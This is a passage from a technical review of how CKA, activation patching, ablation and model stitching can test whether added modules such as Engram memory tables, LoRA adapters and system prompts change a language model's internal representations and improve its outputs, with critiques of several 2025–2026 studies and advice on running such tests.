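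Their results also give a reason to doubt that similarity to deep layers is an advantage in itself. Vectors from around layer 6 of Qwen reduced the training loss most, and vectors from deeper layers sometimes increased it. The researchers suggest that a small model can't easily interpret the more abstract states of deeper layers. An early layer that resembles a deep Qwen layer may therefore contain information that the rest of the small model can't use.

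### Does a built-in memory act like extra depth?

The term "effective depth" combines the claim that some information appears in earlier layers than it otherwise would with the claim that the remaining layers then do additional work, as they would in a deeper model. The first claim has reasonably good evidence, at least for named entities, because the reported Engram shift is larger than averaging would normally produce and the logit lens results also support it. The second has much less support, because both tests would give similar results if the memory inserted useful vectors and the other layers did the same work as before.

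Some of the best evidence for the second claim comes from validation loss rather than CKA. Cheng and colleagues moved a single memory of fixed size from layer to layer in their 12-layer model. Loss was lowest with the memory at layer 2 (1.770, compared with 1.808 for the baseline), and the benefit shrank as they moved the memory deeper. This fits the idea that the memory takes over work from early layers, but it also fits the more general explanation that information is more useful when more layers remain to process it.

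They also point out that Engram-27B improved most on tests that require more than recall. Its score rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual knowledge. If the table simply stored facts, the factual tests should have improved more. Extra capacity for reasoning is one possible explanation, but the comparison rests on one run of each model, and scores rise more easily on some benchmarks than on others.

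A result from image generation suggests checking whether the memory's contents matter. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) trained one model with a learned Engram table and another with a table of frozen random numbers. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 2.43 with the learned table and 2.53 with the random one. Switching off the memory in a trained model raised the distance to 115. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from the added pathway, not from the table's contents.

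The figure of 115 exaggerates the pathway's value, as with Engram's own ablation, because the model had never trained without the pathway. The small difference between the two tables is more informative. A random table still gives each short sequence its own recognisable vector, which later layers can learn to interpret. Language models may depend more on what the table has learned, but the same control would be useful for them. If a model with a random table showed the same CKA shift, the shift would not be evidence that the model retrieves stored knowledge.

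The most direct test of whether the memory acts like extra depth would compare Engram with deeper models. If 30 layers with memory are equivalent to 37 without it, Engram's later layers should resemble layers 31 to 37 of a 37-layer baseline, and the two models should score similarly on the benchmarks where the memory helps most. A 30-layer baseline has no layers 31 to 37, so even a perfect CKA comparison with it cannot show how Engram uses the layers that the memory supposedly frees.

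Other teams' attempts to reproduce Engram's benefits have had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues found that it improved on their baseline by 0.79 points. Cheng, Guan and colleagues found a gain of 0.48 points in their larger models and a loss of 0.59 in their smaller ones, which have 0.92 billion parameters. They suggest that the table in the smaller models was too small, so too many sequences shared rows. Their CKA analysis included Engram, but they say only that its similarity to Qwen was weaker or appeared later than the grafted model's, not whether it was stronger or appeared earlier than the baseline's.

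*Conditional Memory for Small Language Models* (2026), which describes itself as an independent replication, found no benefit from Engram in models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. It suggests that Engram may help only at a much larger scale and mentions a model with 671 billion parameters, but the largest Engram model that Cheng and colleagues trained has about 40 billion. Its experiments included adding tables to a frozen 4-billion-parameter model and fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model, all on a single consumer graphics card. A model that has already learned to recognise common phrases in its early layers may have little use for a table that does the same, so a table's failure to help such a model does not contradict the results for models trained with a memory from the start.

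## What has CKA shown about adapters, fine-tuning and frozen hosts?

A researcher who fine-tunes a pretrained model or adds an adapter to it can compare the result with the original, without training a second model from scratch. The two versions also start from the same coordinates. Such comparisons have found large differences between training methods. In one, two tuned versions of the same language model had similar accuracy on a new task, but their similarity to the original was 0.94 and 0.56. It is harder to tell which layers cause such a difference or whether it affects what the model can do.

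### Changes build up from layer to layer

Usama and Chang cite a 2021 study by Phang and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning mainly modifies later layers. This finding doesn't imply that training changed the weights of those layers most, because changes in earlier layers also alter the output of later ones.

Let $e^{(\ell)}$ be the difference between the tuned and the original hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$. To describe how a prompt's effect spreads, Usama and Chang approximate what a layer does to a small difference in its input. For a tuned model, we also have to add $d^{(\ell)}$, the difference that the layer's own altered weights introduce:

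$$e^{(\ell)} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e^{(\ell-1)} + d^{(\ell)}$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Suppose that response is negligible and every layer introduces a difference of the same size. The displacement after 24 layers is then about 4.9 times that after the first layer if the differences point in unrelated directions, and 24 times if they all point the same way. Hidden states usually grow with depth too, which offsets some of this. Even so, equal changes in every layer would produce a roughly steady fall in the CKA score through the network.

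A researcher can find where training made the difference by feeding the original and tuned versions of a single layer the same inputs, taken from the original model, and comparing the outputs. This removes differences inherited from earlier layers. Switching adapters on in one layer at a time has a similar purpose.

The profile also depends on the host. When Usama and Chang added system prompts, CKA fell most steeply within the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters. Those changes came from prompts, not training, but they are a reason not to expect one typical profile for all hosts.

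### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of tuning Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. They trained models on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then used six general benchmarks to measure what the models had forgotten. Both methods could reach high accuracy on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

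They then ran the original and tuned models on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They chose models with similar accuracy on the new task, so the gap doesn't simply reflect how much each had learned.

The measure was CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, although it is labelled CKA in the graph's caption. The scores are therefore not comparable with ordinary CKA scores in other studies. The description of the test also omits the number of neighbours, the layer and the sample size.

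The score of 0.56 can't be converted into a share of lost neighbours without knowing how the code normalised it. The formula that Shenfeld and colleagues give counts only pairs that are neighbours in both models, in the denominator as well as the numerator. If a tuned model keeps half of each input's neighbours and all the inner products between neighbours are equal, this formula gives 1, the same score as for an unchanged model. Normalising each model by all of its own neighbour pairs would instead give 0.5. The gap between 0.94 and 0.56 is large under either version.

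Does reinforcement learning itself protect the representations? Other experiments in the paper suggest that what matters is how far the model's outputs move. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at clothing. These are the shares of the variation in forgetting that different quantities explained:

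| Change between the original and tuned network | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task (KL divergence from the original) | 96% |
| Hidden activations (displacement, two versions) | 52–55% |
| Weights (three versions) | 34–58% |

The amount of forgetting differed between training methods that displaced the activations equally, but not between methods with the same KL divergence. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to keep the outputs as close to the original as full accuracy allowed. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

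These predictors did not include CKNNA, so it might do better than displacement. But the results are a reason not to treat a large internal change as a measure of damage. For a module on a language model, the KL divergence between the predictions with the module on and off takes little compute and should be reported with any similarity score.

In on/off comparisons, it is safer to keep a LoRA correction separate from the host's weights than to merge it into them, because rounding can damage the correction. In bfloat16, a compact number format, a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight leaves that weight as it was. Subtracting a merged correction may therefore fail to restore the original weights exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the same rounding explained an earlier report that reinforcement learning changes only a few of a model's weights. With a more precise format, the models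 performed equally well and the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

### Why a low-rank change can lower CKA more

All the training methods Shenfeld and colleagues tested changed the weights at full rank. LoRA, by design, changes a layer's output in only a few directions. This difference matters when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because CKA depends on both the size of a change and how concentrated it is.

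Let $X$ be the centred hidden states of the original model and $E$ the centred change, with relative size $\epsilon=\|E\|_F/\|X\|_F$. In the simplest case, $E$ uses directions that $X$ does not use and is uncorrelated with $X$ across examples. The new Gram matrix is then the old one plus $EE^\top$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^4\,\gamma_X/\gamma_E}}$$

where $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_E$ are the participation ratios of the original states and of the change. For a host with $\gamma_X=50$, this gives:

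| Relative size of the change | One direction ($\gamma_E=1$) | Eight directions ($\gamma_E=8$) | Fifty directions ($\gamma_E=50$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

A change half as large as the hidden states can thus leave CKA at 0.97 or halve it. A lower CKA for LoRA than for full fine-tuning would not be enough to show that LoRA had moved the hidden states further. The effect should be clearest just after a single modified layer. When many layers are modified, each adds its own correction and later layers process the results, so the total change can spread over many more directions than the rank of any one correction.

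Usama and Chang's measurements fit this only in part. Prompts whose effects were concentrated in fewer directions pushed more layers below their CKA cutoff of 0.95, with rank correlations of −0.59 to −0.79. But concentration had no clear effect once they accounted for the size of the change. They suggest that size and concentration may be too closely linked in their prompts to separate, and 20 prompts per model gave them little data for doing so.

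### The same weights with and without a prompt

A system prompt resembles prefix tuning, although it is not a module. In both cases, the weights and the user's text stay fixed, and the addition affects the text's hidden states through attention. Usama and Chang's study is therefore a useful model for an on/off comparison.

They started with three possibilities: a prompt might change only the first and last few layers, all layers about equally, or particular layers depending on the instruction. They wrote 20 prompts, four of each of five kinds, and ran each one with 100 user queries. The table gives the average share of layers below the cutoff in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

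| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers with CKA below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Act as a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Respond to the user | 4.9% |

The affected layers formed continuous bands, and their number depended on the instruction, which supports the third possibility. Prompt length does not explain the differences, since the safety prompts were only slightly longer on average than the persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8). The host mattered as much as the prompt. In the Qwen family, the overall share rose from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, then hardly changed up to 72 billion. In the LLaMA family, it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion. A module's profile in a small host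 may therefore be a poor guide to its profile in a larger one.

Usama and Chang interpret low CKA as a sign that the computation was restructured rather than merely perturbed. Their own analysis makes this distinction doubtful, because they attribute the order of the five categories mainly to how much the hidden states changed. Persona prompts changed the hidden states more, so CKA fell further. The prompts may also have reorganised the computation, but a larger disturbance alone could have produced the same scores.

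A control matched for the size of the addition would help to tell these apart. The researcher could shuffle the added module's output vectors among the tokens before adding them back, so that the host receives the same vectors at the wrong tokens. If CKA falls as far as it does with the real output, the drop reflects the size of the addition. A different drop would show that it matters which token receives which vector.

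Procrustes distance and cosine similarity, the other two measures in the study, don't fill this gap. The minimal prompts are more useful as a control, because they show how much CKA falls when a prompt contains almost no instructions. The result for safety prompts is persuasive mainly because it is statistically indistinguishable from the result for minimal prompts.

Their justification for the 0.95 cutoff is weaker. A split-half comparison under identical prompts gave an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place the cutoff about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures put it only about 16 below. More importantly, runs of the same weights agree closely enough to allow a much stricter cutoff. Moving it to 0.99 raised the highest share of affected layers among the 14 models from 68.8% to 81.8%, and moving it to 0.90 lowered it to 54.5%. The ranking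 of the models hardly changed, so the cutoff is adequate for comparing models but not for counting how many layers a prompt affects.

The activation patching experiment, in which replacing the low-CKA layers had the larger effect, also needs a control for depth, because a layer's position matters whatever its CKA. Replacing all the hidden states after the last layer with those from the run without the prompt gives the same next-token prediction as that run. When the replacement is made after an early layer, the prompt can still influence the text through attention in all the later layers. In models where the lowest scores occur late, depth alone could therefore explain part of the larger effect. Comparing low-CKA and high-CKA layers at similar depths would rule out this explanation. Patching between runs with a module on and off needs the same control.

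### Removing what the frozen host contributes

Two adapted versions of the same frozen host can have a CKA near 1 even if their modules do unrelated things, because the host supplies most of every hidden state.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FlyPrompt*, subtract the host's share first. They study image classifiers that learn from a changing stream of pictures. The host is a frozen vision transformer, and each stage of the stream has its own small set of trainable vectors, called an expert. For a common set of images, let $Z_t$ hold the features with expert $t$ active, and let $Z^{\text{com}}$ hold the features from the host and any parameters that all the experts share. Yan and colleagues compute linear CKA between experts from the residuals

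$$\tilde Z_t = Z_t - Z^{\text{com}}$$

The patterns from the earlier four-input case show why this helps. Suppose the host contributes the feature $10a$, one expert adds $b$, and another adds $c$ instead. CKA between $[10a, b]$ and $[10a, c]$ is 0.9999. Subtracting the host's feature leaves $b$ and $c$, and CKA between them is 0. The first score is high because the two complete representations are nearly the same, and the second is 0 because the experts' additions have nothing in common.

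Yan and colleagues conclude from the residual scores that the experts of an existing method, MVP, specialise in distinct features, and that choosing the right expert for each image is therefore important. Their accuracy results for MVP don't support the second conclusion. When they replaced MVP's component for choosing experts with their own, final accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets, for example from 63.2% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100. The same replacement raised accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points in another method, MISA. Other weaknesses, such as its output layer, may have held MVP back, but distinct residuals did not guarantee that a different way of choosing experts would improve accuracy.

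Subtracting the host's features can also make CKA scores misleading. CKA ignores overall size, so two modules that do almost nothing can appear completely different because their tiny residuals are unrelated. The score therefore has to be reported with the size of each residual relative to the host's features. The residuals may also spread over more directions than the host's features, which raises the score that ordinary CKA gives unrelated residuals by chance, so debiased CKA is the better choice.

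Two modules with exactly opposite effects are another blind spot. If one adds $E$ and the other adds $-E$, the CKA between their residuals is 1. A frozen host provides shared coordinates, so there is no need to ignore direction here. The cosine between the two residual matrices,

$$\frac{\langle E_1, E_2\rangle}{\|E_1\|_F\,\|E_2\|_F},$$

is −1 in this case. Without centring, it also detects whether two modules add different fixed vectors to every token, which centred CKA cannot do.

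Usama and Chang claim that restrictive and permissive safety instructions are indistinguishable inside the model, but their CKA scores don't capture the direction of the change. Their probe used the differences in hidden states from the no-prompt run, but they put the permissive prompt in the same category as the three restrictive ones, so the probe was not required to distinguish them. The cosine between the differences for the restrictive and permissive prompts would show whether both kinds of instruction shift the hidden states in the same direction.

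The method depends on the host language model staying frozen. A researcher could train the same LoRA module on it from several random seeds and compare the residuals to see whether training produces the same internal change each time.

### A frozen host that lost general ability

Zheng and colleagues attached a memory to a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, and the model became worse at general tasks. Their full results compare this loss with the loss from fine-tuning. They trained the models on about 16 million samples of driving data. BDD and CNK are driving exams, and the other five tests measure general abilities. All scores are percentages.

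| Test | Original | Memory only, host frozen | Full fine-tuning, no memory | Memory and host trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | 50.59 | 55.73 | 56.91 | 62.45 |
| CNK | 78.01 | 79.39 | 79.39 | 81.02 |
| MMLU | 60.48 | 51.57 | 57.00 | 51.64 |
| HellaSwag | 66.48 | 58.63 | 62.44 | 58.93 |
| PIQA | 75.68 | 70.78 | 73.01 | 69.21 |
| WinoGrande | 64.48 | 60.14 | 63.06 | 59.35 |
| SciQ | 95.90 | 93.80 | 92.60 | 92.10 |

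Freezing the host did not limit the loss of general performance. The frozen host with a memory lost an average of 5.6 points on the general tests, compared with 3.0 for full fine-tuning, and gained slightly less on BDD. It did better only on SciQ. These are single runs, so small differences may be chance, but a fall of 8.9 points on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance.

One possible reason is that this kind of memory has a row for every possible key, so every lookup retrieves vectors, even for a question about history. Training on driving data may have shaped those vectors, and the gate can shrink their contribution but can't make it exactly zero.

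Zheng and colleagues report CKA scores only for the mixture-of-experts models they trained from scratch, not for this experiment. An on/off comparison would be unusually clean, because switching off the memory restores the original Qwen model exactly. A researcher could measure displacement and CKA on driving questions and on MMLU questions. If the memory moved the hidden states about as far on both, its effect would not depend on whether its contents were relevant. If it moved them much less on MMLU, the lost points would have to come from small changes in directions to which the output is sensitive, and CKA could easily miss those changes.

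## Does a changed representation mean that the module does useful work?

A module does useful work only if later layers respond to what it adds and their response improves the output. For small changes, there is a simple approximation for the size of that response. Let $e_i$ be the change in hidden state $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of some output score $L$, which is the direction in which a small push to that state raises $L$ fastest. Then

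$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \langle g_i, e_i\rangle$$

CKA and displacement are computed from the hidden states alone, without the gradient $g_i$. A small change along the gradient can alter the answer, even though a larger change at right angles to it can leave the output almost the same.

The patterns $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the four-input case show both errors. Suppose the host has the features $[10a, b]$ and answers "yes" whenever the second feature is positive. A module that turns $10a$ into $10(a+c)$ lowers CKA to 0.50 and displaces the hidden states by about 100%, but all four answers stay the same. If the module instead turns $b$ into $c$, two of the four answers change, although CKA stays at 0.9999 and the states are displaced by 14%. Davari and colleagues produced the first error in a real image classifier, where CKA fell almost to 0 while accuracy stayed above 90%.

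### The layers that change and the layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that training changes most also matter most for the task. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, without adding a module. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each.

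They measured change in three ways. They calculated the KL divergence between each head's original and tuned attention patterns, used the logit lens to see how well each layer's hidden states already predicted the correct answer, and calculated CKA between the original and tuned model at every layer. CKA was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, at about 0.7 to 0.9, and the logit-lens results also changed mostly in later layers.

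To find the parts that matter, they used edge attribution patching. An edge connects the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The method compares a normal input $x$ with a corrupted version $x'$, in which a mask replaces the important words, such as "tedious" in a film review. The score for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$S_{u\to v} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\langle \nabla_{a_v} L(x),\; \Delta a_{v,x}\rangle\,\big|$$

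where $\Delta a_{v,x}$ is the change in $v$'s input when $u$ receives the corrupted text, and $L$ is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the best wrong one. This is the same approximation as before, applied to one edge at a time.

Li and colleagues checked the approximation with actual activation patching. Replacing the contributions of the 400 highest-scoring edges with those from the corrupted run lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. Keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of performance. The method therefore found edges that matter more than most, but others matter too, since replacing random edges also lowered performance by about half.

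Importance was concentrated in a few layers. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has everything. In a 16-layer model, for example, it would be 0.5 if four layers shared all the importance equally. The entropy was 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and consistently higher for attention change. The method creates part of this difference, because it counts only the top 400 edges towards importance but every head towards attention change.

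Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. They conclude that the size of an internal change is "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance, but give no correlation coefficient. Their plots compare importance with attention change and show CKA separately, so the study does not establish how closely CKA matches importance.

CKA and edge attribution would disagree to some extent even if every change had been useful. CKA at a late layer includes changes that began in earlier layers, whereas an edge's score applies to a single connection. Edge attribution also finds components that the tuned model uses but that did the same job before tuning, so a layer can be essential to the task even though training hardly changed it. Restoring the original weights of one component at a time and measuring how much of the improvement disappears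 would show more directly which changes matter.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment on the effect of changing particular components. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at unrelated tasks, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more components. When they froze the shared components and trained only the remaining parameters, the models did better on the unrelated task than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases, by 2% to 84%. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components would show whether the choice of components matters or whether training fewer parameters is enough to explain the improvement.

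### Reliance and benefit

The obvious way to test an added module is to switch it off and see how far the model's scores fall. When Cheng and colleagues did this with Engram, scores fell far more on factual tests than on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer and attention can find it without the memory module. The model kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, the largest drop, and 93% on the Chinese reading test C3, the smallest.

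They concentrate on these two kinds of test because the model never trained without its memory, so removing it could add noise to the results on tasks that combine several abilities. The ablation therefore gives little evidence about reasoning, where their CKA result, that Engram acts like extra depth, would matter most.

The ablation measures how much Engram-27B relies on its memory, not how much better the model is for having one. Engram-27B scores 50.7 on TriviaQA and keeps 29% of that, or about 15, when the memory is removed after training, a drop of about 36 points. The baseline, which trained without a memory, scores 48.8, so training with one adds only 1.9 points. The baseline's ordinary weights probably learned many of the facts that Engram-27B keeps in its table.

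*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar degree of reliance in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model with Engram layers. Setting its memory tables to zero lowered its score on PopQA, a test about little-known entities, from 52.4 to about 15.6. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that removing the memory simply disrupts the whole model, since a general disruption should also have damaged the sentences. But the drop in score still measures only how much the model relies on its memory, because there is no version trained without one for comparison.

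A model can also learn to make almost no use of a large memory. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models trained with hashed tables of short token sequences, much like Engram's. In both models, the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's table removed 1.77 billion parameters but changed its loss on new text by less than 0.001 nats per token, and Vollmer released both models without their tables. An optimizer error affected all of pretraining, so the result may not apply to other training runs.

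An average loss can also hide a rare benefit. If a memory lowered the loss on one token in 10,000 by 5 nats, making that token 148 times as probable, the average loss would fall by only 0.0005 nats. Before discarding a module because the average barely improves, a researcher should test it separately on the rare names and phrases it is supposed to help with.

### The table's contents or the extra pathway?

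Switching off a memory removes both the information in its table and the pathway that carries a vector for each short sequence into the host model. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, the image generators with a learned table had the same kind of lookup, gate and pathway as those with a frozen random table, so comparing them shows what learning the table's contents adds.

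Learning the table's contents improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) only from 2.527 to 2.426. The random table had a better Inception Score, another measure of image quality, at 285 against 259 for the learned table.

By contrast, replacing the values in the learned table with random numbers after training lowered the intact model's top-ranked image token to an average rank of 1,314. The other layers had adapted to the learned vectors and could not use the new ones, whereas the generator trained with a random table had adapted to that table from the start.

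The study also shows that a model can rely heavily on a module without benefiting from it. Switching off the memory ruined the trained generator's images, yet every version with a memory had a worse FID than an ordinary generator of the same total size, which scored 2.02. The generator would have produced better images if the memory's parameters had gone into the ordinary layers instead.

In a further test, the researchers deliberately looked up the wrong table rows, using tokens from other images of either the same class or a different one, while the rest of the generator processed the original image. The KL divergence from the normal predictions was almost the same in both cases, 0.215 and 0.216. The researchers concluded that the memory does not retrieve content specific to a class. However, the generator did depend on which rows it received, because the normal lookup would have a divergence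 of 0, and with either substitute the token normally ranked first fell to an average rank of about 4.5.

None of this tests language models. A learned table could matter more for text, because a book's title can determine its author, while a few neighbouring image tokens may never determine the next one.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the module does useful work. They compressed the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per number, which makes the stored vectors less precise but leaves the pathway in place. PopQA accuracy fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 for the least popular quarter of entities and by 1.5 for the most popular. Using the compressed tables only to calculate the gates made no measurable difference. Using them only for the content that the gates let through lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, so the loss came from the damaged content.

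This change is still made after training, so it shows that the model relies on the table's contents. A model trained with a frozen random table might have learned the same facts in its other weights, but we would have to train one to find out how well it learns them.

The compression results also show how a small average change can decide an answer. When the question is who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model outputs the correct answer, Anthony Burgess, but the compressed version outputs Ellen Gilchrist. One of the gates is 0.035 at the word "The" and 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Chen and colleagues used the sizes of the gate and the stored vector to estimate how much an error in each lookup would affect the residual stream. On PopQA, 1% of the lookups in the second memory layer accounted for 54% of the total estimated effect. A CKA score calculated over all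 tokens might barely change if the memory failed only on those lookups.

### When a memory helps and when it harms

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added Engram memories to the pretrained models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B and trained them on biology problems about laboratory protocols and chemistry problems about molecules. The table gives the share of correct or successful answers.

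| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With memory | Qwen3-8B | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in protocols | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Putting protocol steps in order | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Answering questions on protocols | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Editing molecules | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Improving a molecule's properties | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Understanding molecular structure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

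The memory clearly helped on some tasks, made little difference on others and lowered one score by 7 points. Some of the gains may come from the extra training data. On protocol questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.55 with LoRA and no memory, and 0.53 with the memory.

Modules can also interfere with each other. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.60 with either LoRA or the memory alone, but only 0.39 with both. Testing each module separately would not have revealed the drop.

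Bi and colleagues then asked whether the memory helps most where the original model struggles. On questions the original model answered inconsistently, the memory raised scores by about 2 points in biology but lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where the original model had reasoned incorrectly, the memory raised scores by 4.7 points.

That last gain of 4.7 points needs a control. When researchers select questions because a model did badly on them, its average score tends to rise on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Running the original model again on the same questions would show how much of the gain is due to the memory. Selection less easily explains why the memory helped with inconsistent answers in biology but made them worse in chemistry.

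The best place for the memory also depended on the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 27 and 28 were best for finding errors, and layers 15 and 16 were best for answering questions. The model did best at ordering steps with no memory. The result for answering questions counts only responses that the scoring program could read, and the model produced fewer of those when the memory was in the middle layers.

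Bi and colleagues also built a router, a rule that uses features of the question to decide whether to switch the memory on. In all three tasks they show for this comparison, the router did better than switching the memory on at random equally often, so it mattered which questions used the memory. But they tuned the router separately for each task and model. They also trained each model only once, so another training run could give different results. The reported variation comes from generating answers three times.

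A memory module changes the hidden states both when it succeeds and when it fails. CKA scores that compare the model with the memory on and off are therefore more informative when the researcher reports them by question type, next to the change in accuracy on the same questions.

### Connecting one model's layers to another's

Separately trained models can't be compared by switching something off, because that would not turn one into the other. Model stitching tests instead whether one model's later layers can use the other's hidden states. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) credits Lenc and Vedaldi with proposing it in 2015. In the terms of *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), a source network $f$ processes the input up to layer $i$, a stitching layer $T$ converts the result, and a receiver network $g$ continues after its own layer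 $j$:

$$\hat y = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big)$$

Both networks stay frozen, and only the connector $T$ is trained. If the combined model performs almost as well as the receiver normally does, the source's hidden states contain what the receiver needs, in a form that $T$ can convert.

There are two main ways to fit the connector. Task loss matching trains it to make the final output correct or, as Klabunde and colleagues mention, to reproduce the receiver's usual output. Direct matching fits $T$ so that the converted states resemble the receiver's own, without using the output. For a linear connector, direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem.

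A connector trained on the output may solve part of the task itself. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and the source's hidden states already reveal the answer. The connector can then map every "yes" input to one typical "yes" state of the receiver and every "no" input to one typical "no" state. The combined model would answer perfectly, even though the connector had discarded everything else in the source's states. This shortcut is harder when the task is to predict the next token of ordinary text, because there are many more possible outputs.

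Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this problem in small image classifiers. Their stitched networks reached high accuracy even when the source layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. The researchers suggest that the connectors found states that differed from those the receiver normally gets but happened to give similar results. Relatedly, *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a connector needs to produce only a small set of states sufficient for the behaviour. A successful stitch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that both networks perform the task in the same way.

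Direct matching has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes errors in directions the receiver doesn't use as heavily as errors in directions it does use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls direct matching "overly penalizing" and output-based training overly forgiving. It proposes training the connector so that the receiver's later layers, up to the one before the output, also behave as they normally would. This makes the yes-or-no shortcut harder, since a single typical state for each answer could not reproduce the normal variation inside those layers.

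Stitching could test the claim that layer 5 of Engram-27B resembles layer 12 of its baseline. The researcher would feed the hidden states from Engram's layer 5 through a linear connector into the baseline's layers 13 to 30, and measure how well the combination predicts text that the connector was not trained on. The control would feed in the baseline's own layer 5 instead. If both combinations did equally well, the connector could be making up for the skipped layers, and the result would not support the claim. If the combination with Engram did much better, Engram's layer 5 would contain more of the information that the baseline's later layers use than the baseline's layer 5 does.

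CKA and stitching are mathematically related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows that the alignment between two representations' kernels can bound the error after stitching. That bound can't be tight in every case. In the example where the module turned $b$ into $c$, CKA was 0.9999, but no linear connector could recover the original answers because $b$ was no longer present.

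A guarantee for stitched models also assumes a connector that can learn to correct rotations and similar changes. A frozen host has no connector between the module and its later layers. In an on/off comparison, a researcher can copy hidden states directly from one run to the other, as Usama and Chang did with system prompts. Because this copying uses no trained connector, only the host's own layers can turn the copied states into an answer.

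It matters which states the researcher copies. Copying every token's complete hidden state from the "on" run into the "off" run, after the last point where the module adds its output, reproduces the "on" run's output. Copying only part of the difference is more informative. The researcher could copy only the states of named entities, or add only the average shift, and measure how much of the module's effect on the answers returns.

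## How should the test be run and reported?

Before computing any scores, a researcher should write down the claim, because it determines which comparison to run. "Switching the memory on rearranges the hidden states" requires an on/off comparison. "Fine-tuning with the memory changes the host more than fine-tuning without it" requires a before/after comparison, and "a model trained with a memory forms its representations in earlier layers" requires separately trained models. The claim should also name the layer, the measure and the kind of text, because someone who can choose among 24 layers and a dozen versions of CKA after seeing the results will usually find a combination that supports the claim.

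### Texts, tokens and hidden states

The texts should not come from the module's training data, since a lookup memory may have stored phrases from it. It helps to compare texts where the module is expected to matter with texts where it isn't, such as driving questions and general questions for a memory about driving.

The rule for choosing tokens must not depend on the scores. Choosing the tokens where a memory module's gate is most open is fine for a claim about those tokens, but it exaggerates the effect on ordinary text. Taking one token from each text keeps the rows of the activation matrices independent. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so if a pilot with 500 texts gives a standard error of 0.01, reducing it to 0.005 takes about 2,000 texts.

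In each run, the researcher records the residual stream just before the module adds its output, just after, and after every later layer. The change at the insertion point is the module's direct contribution, and the later recordings show whether the host model amplifies that change, cancels it or passes it on. Both runs should use the same batches and padding, because a graphics card may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which alters the rounding.

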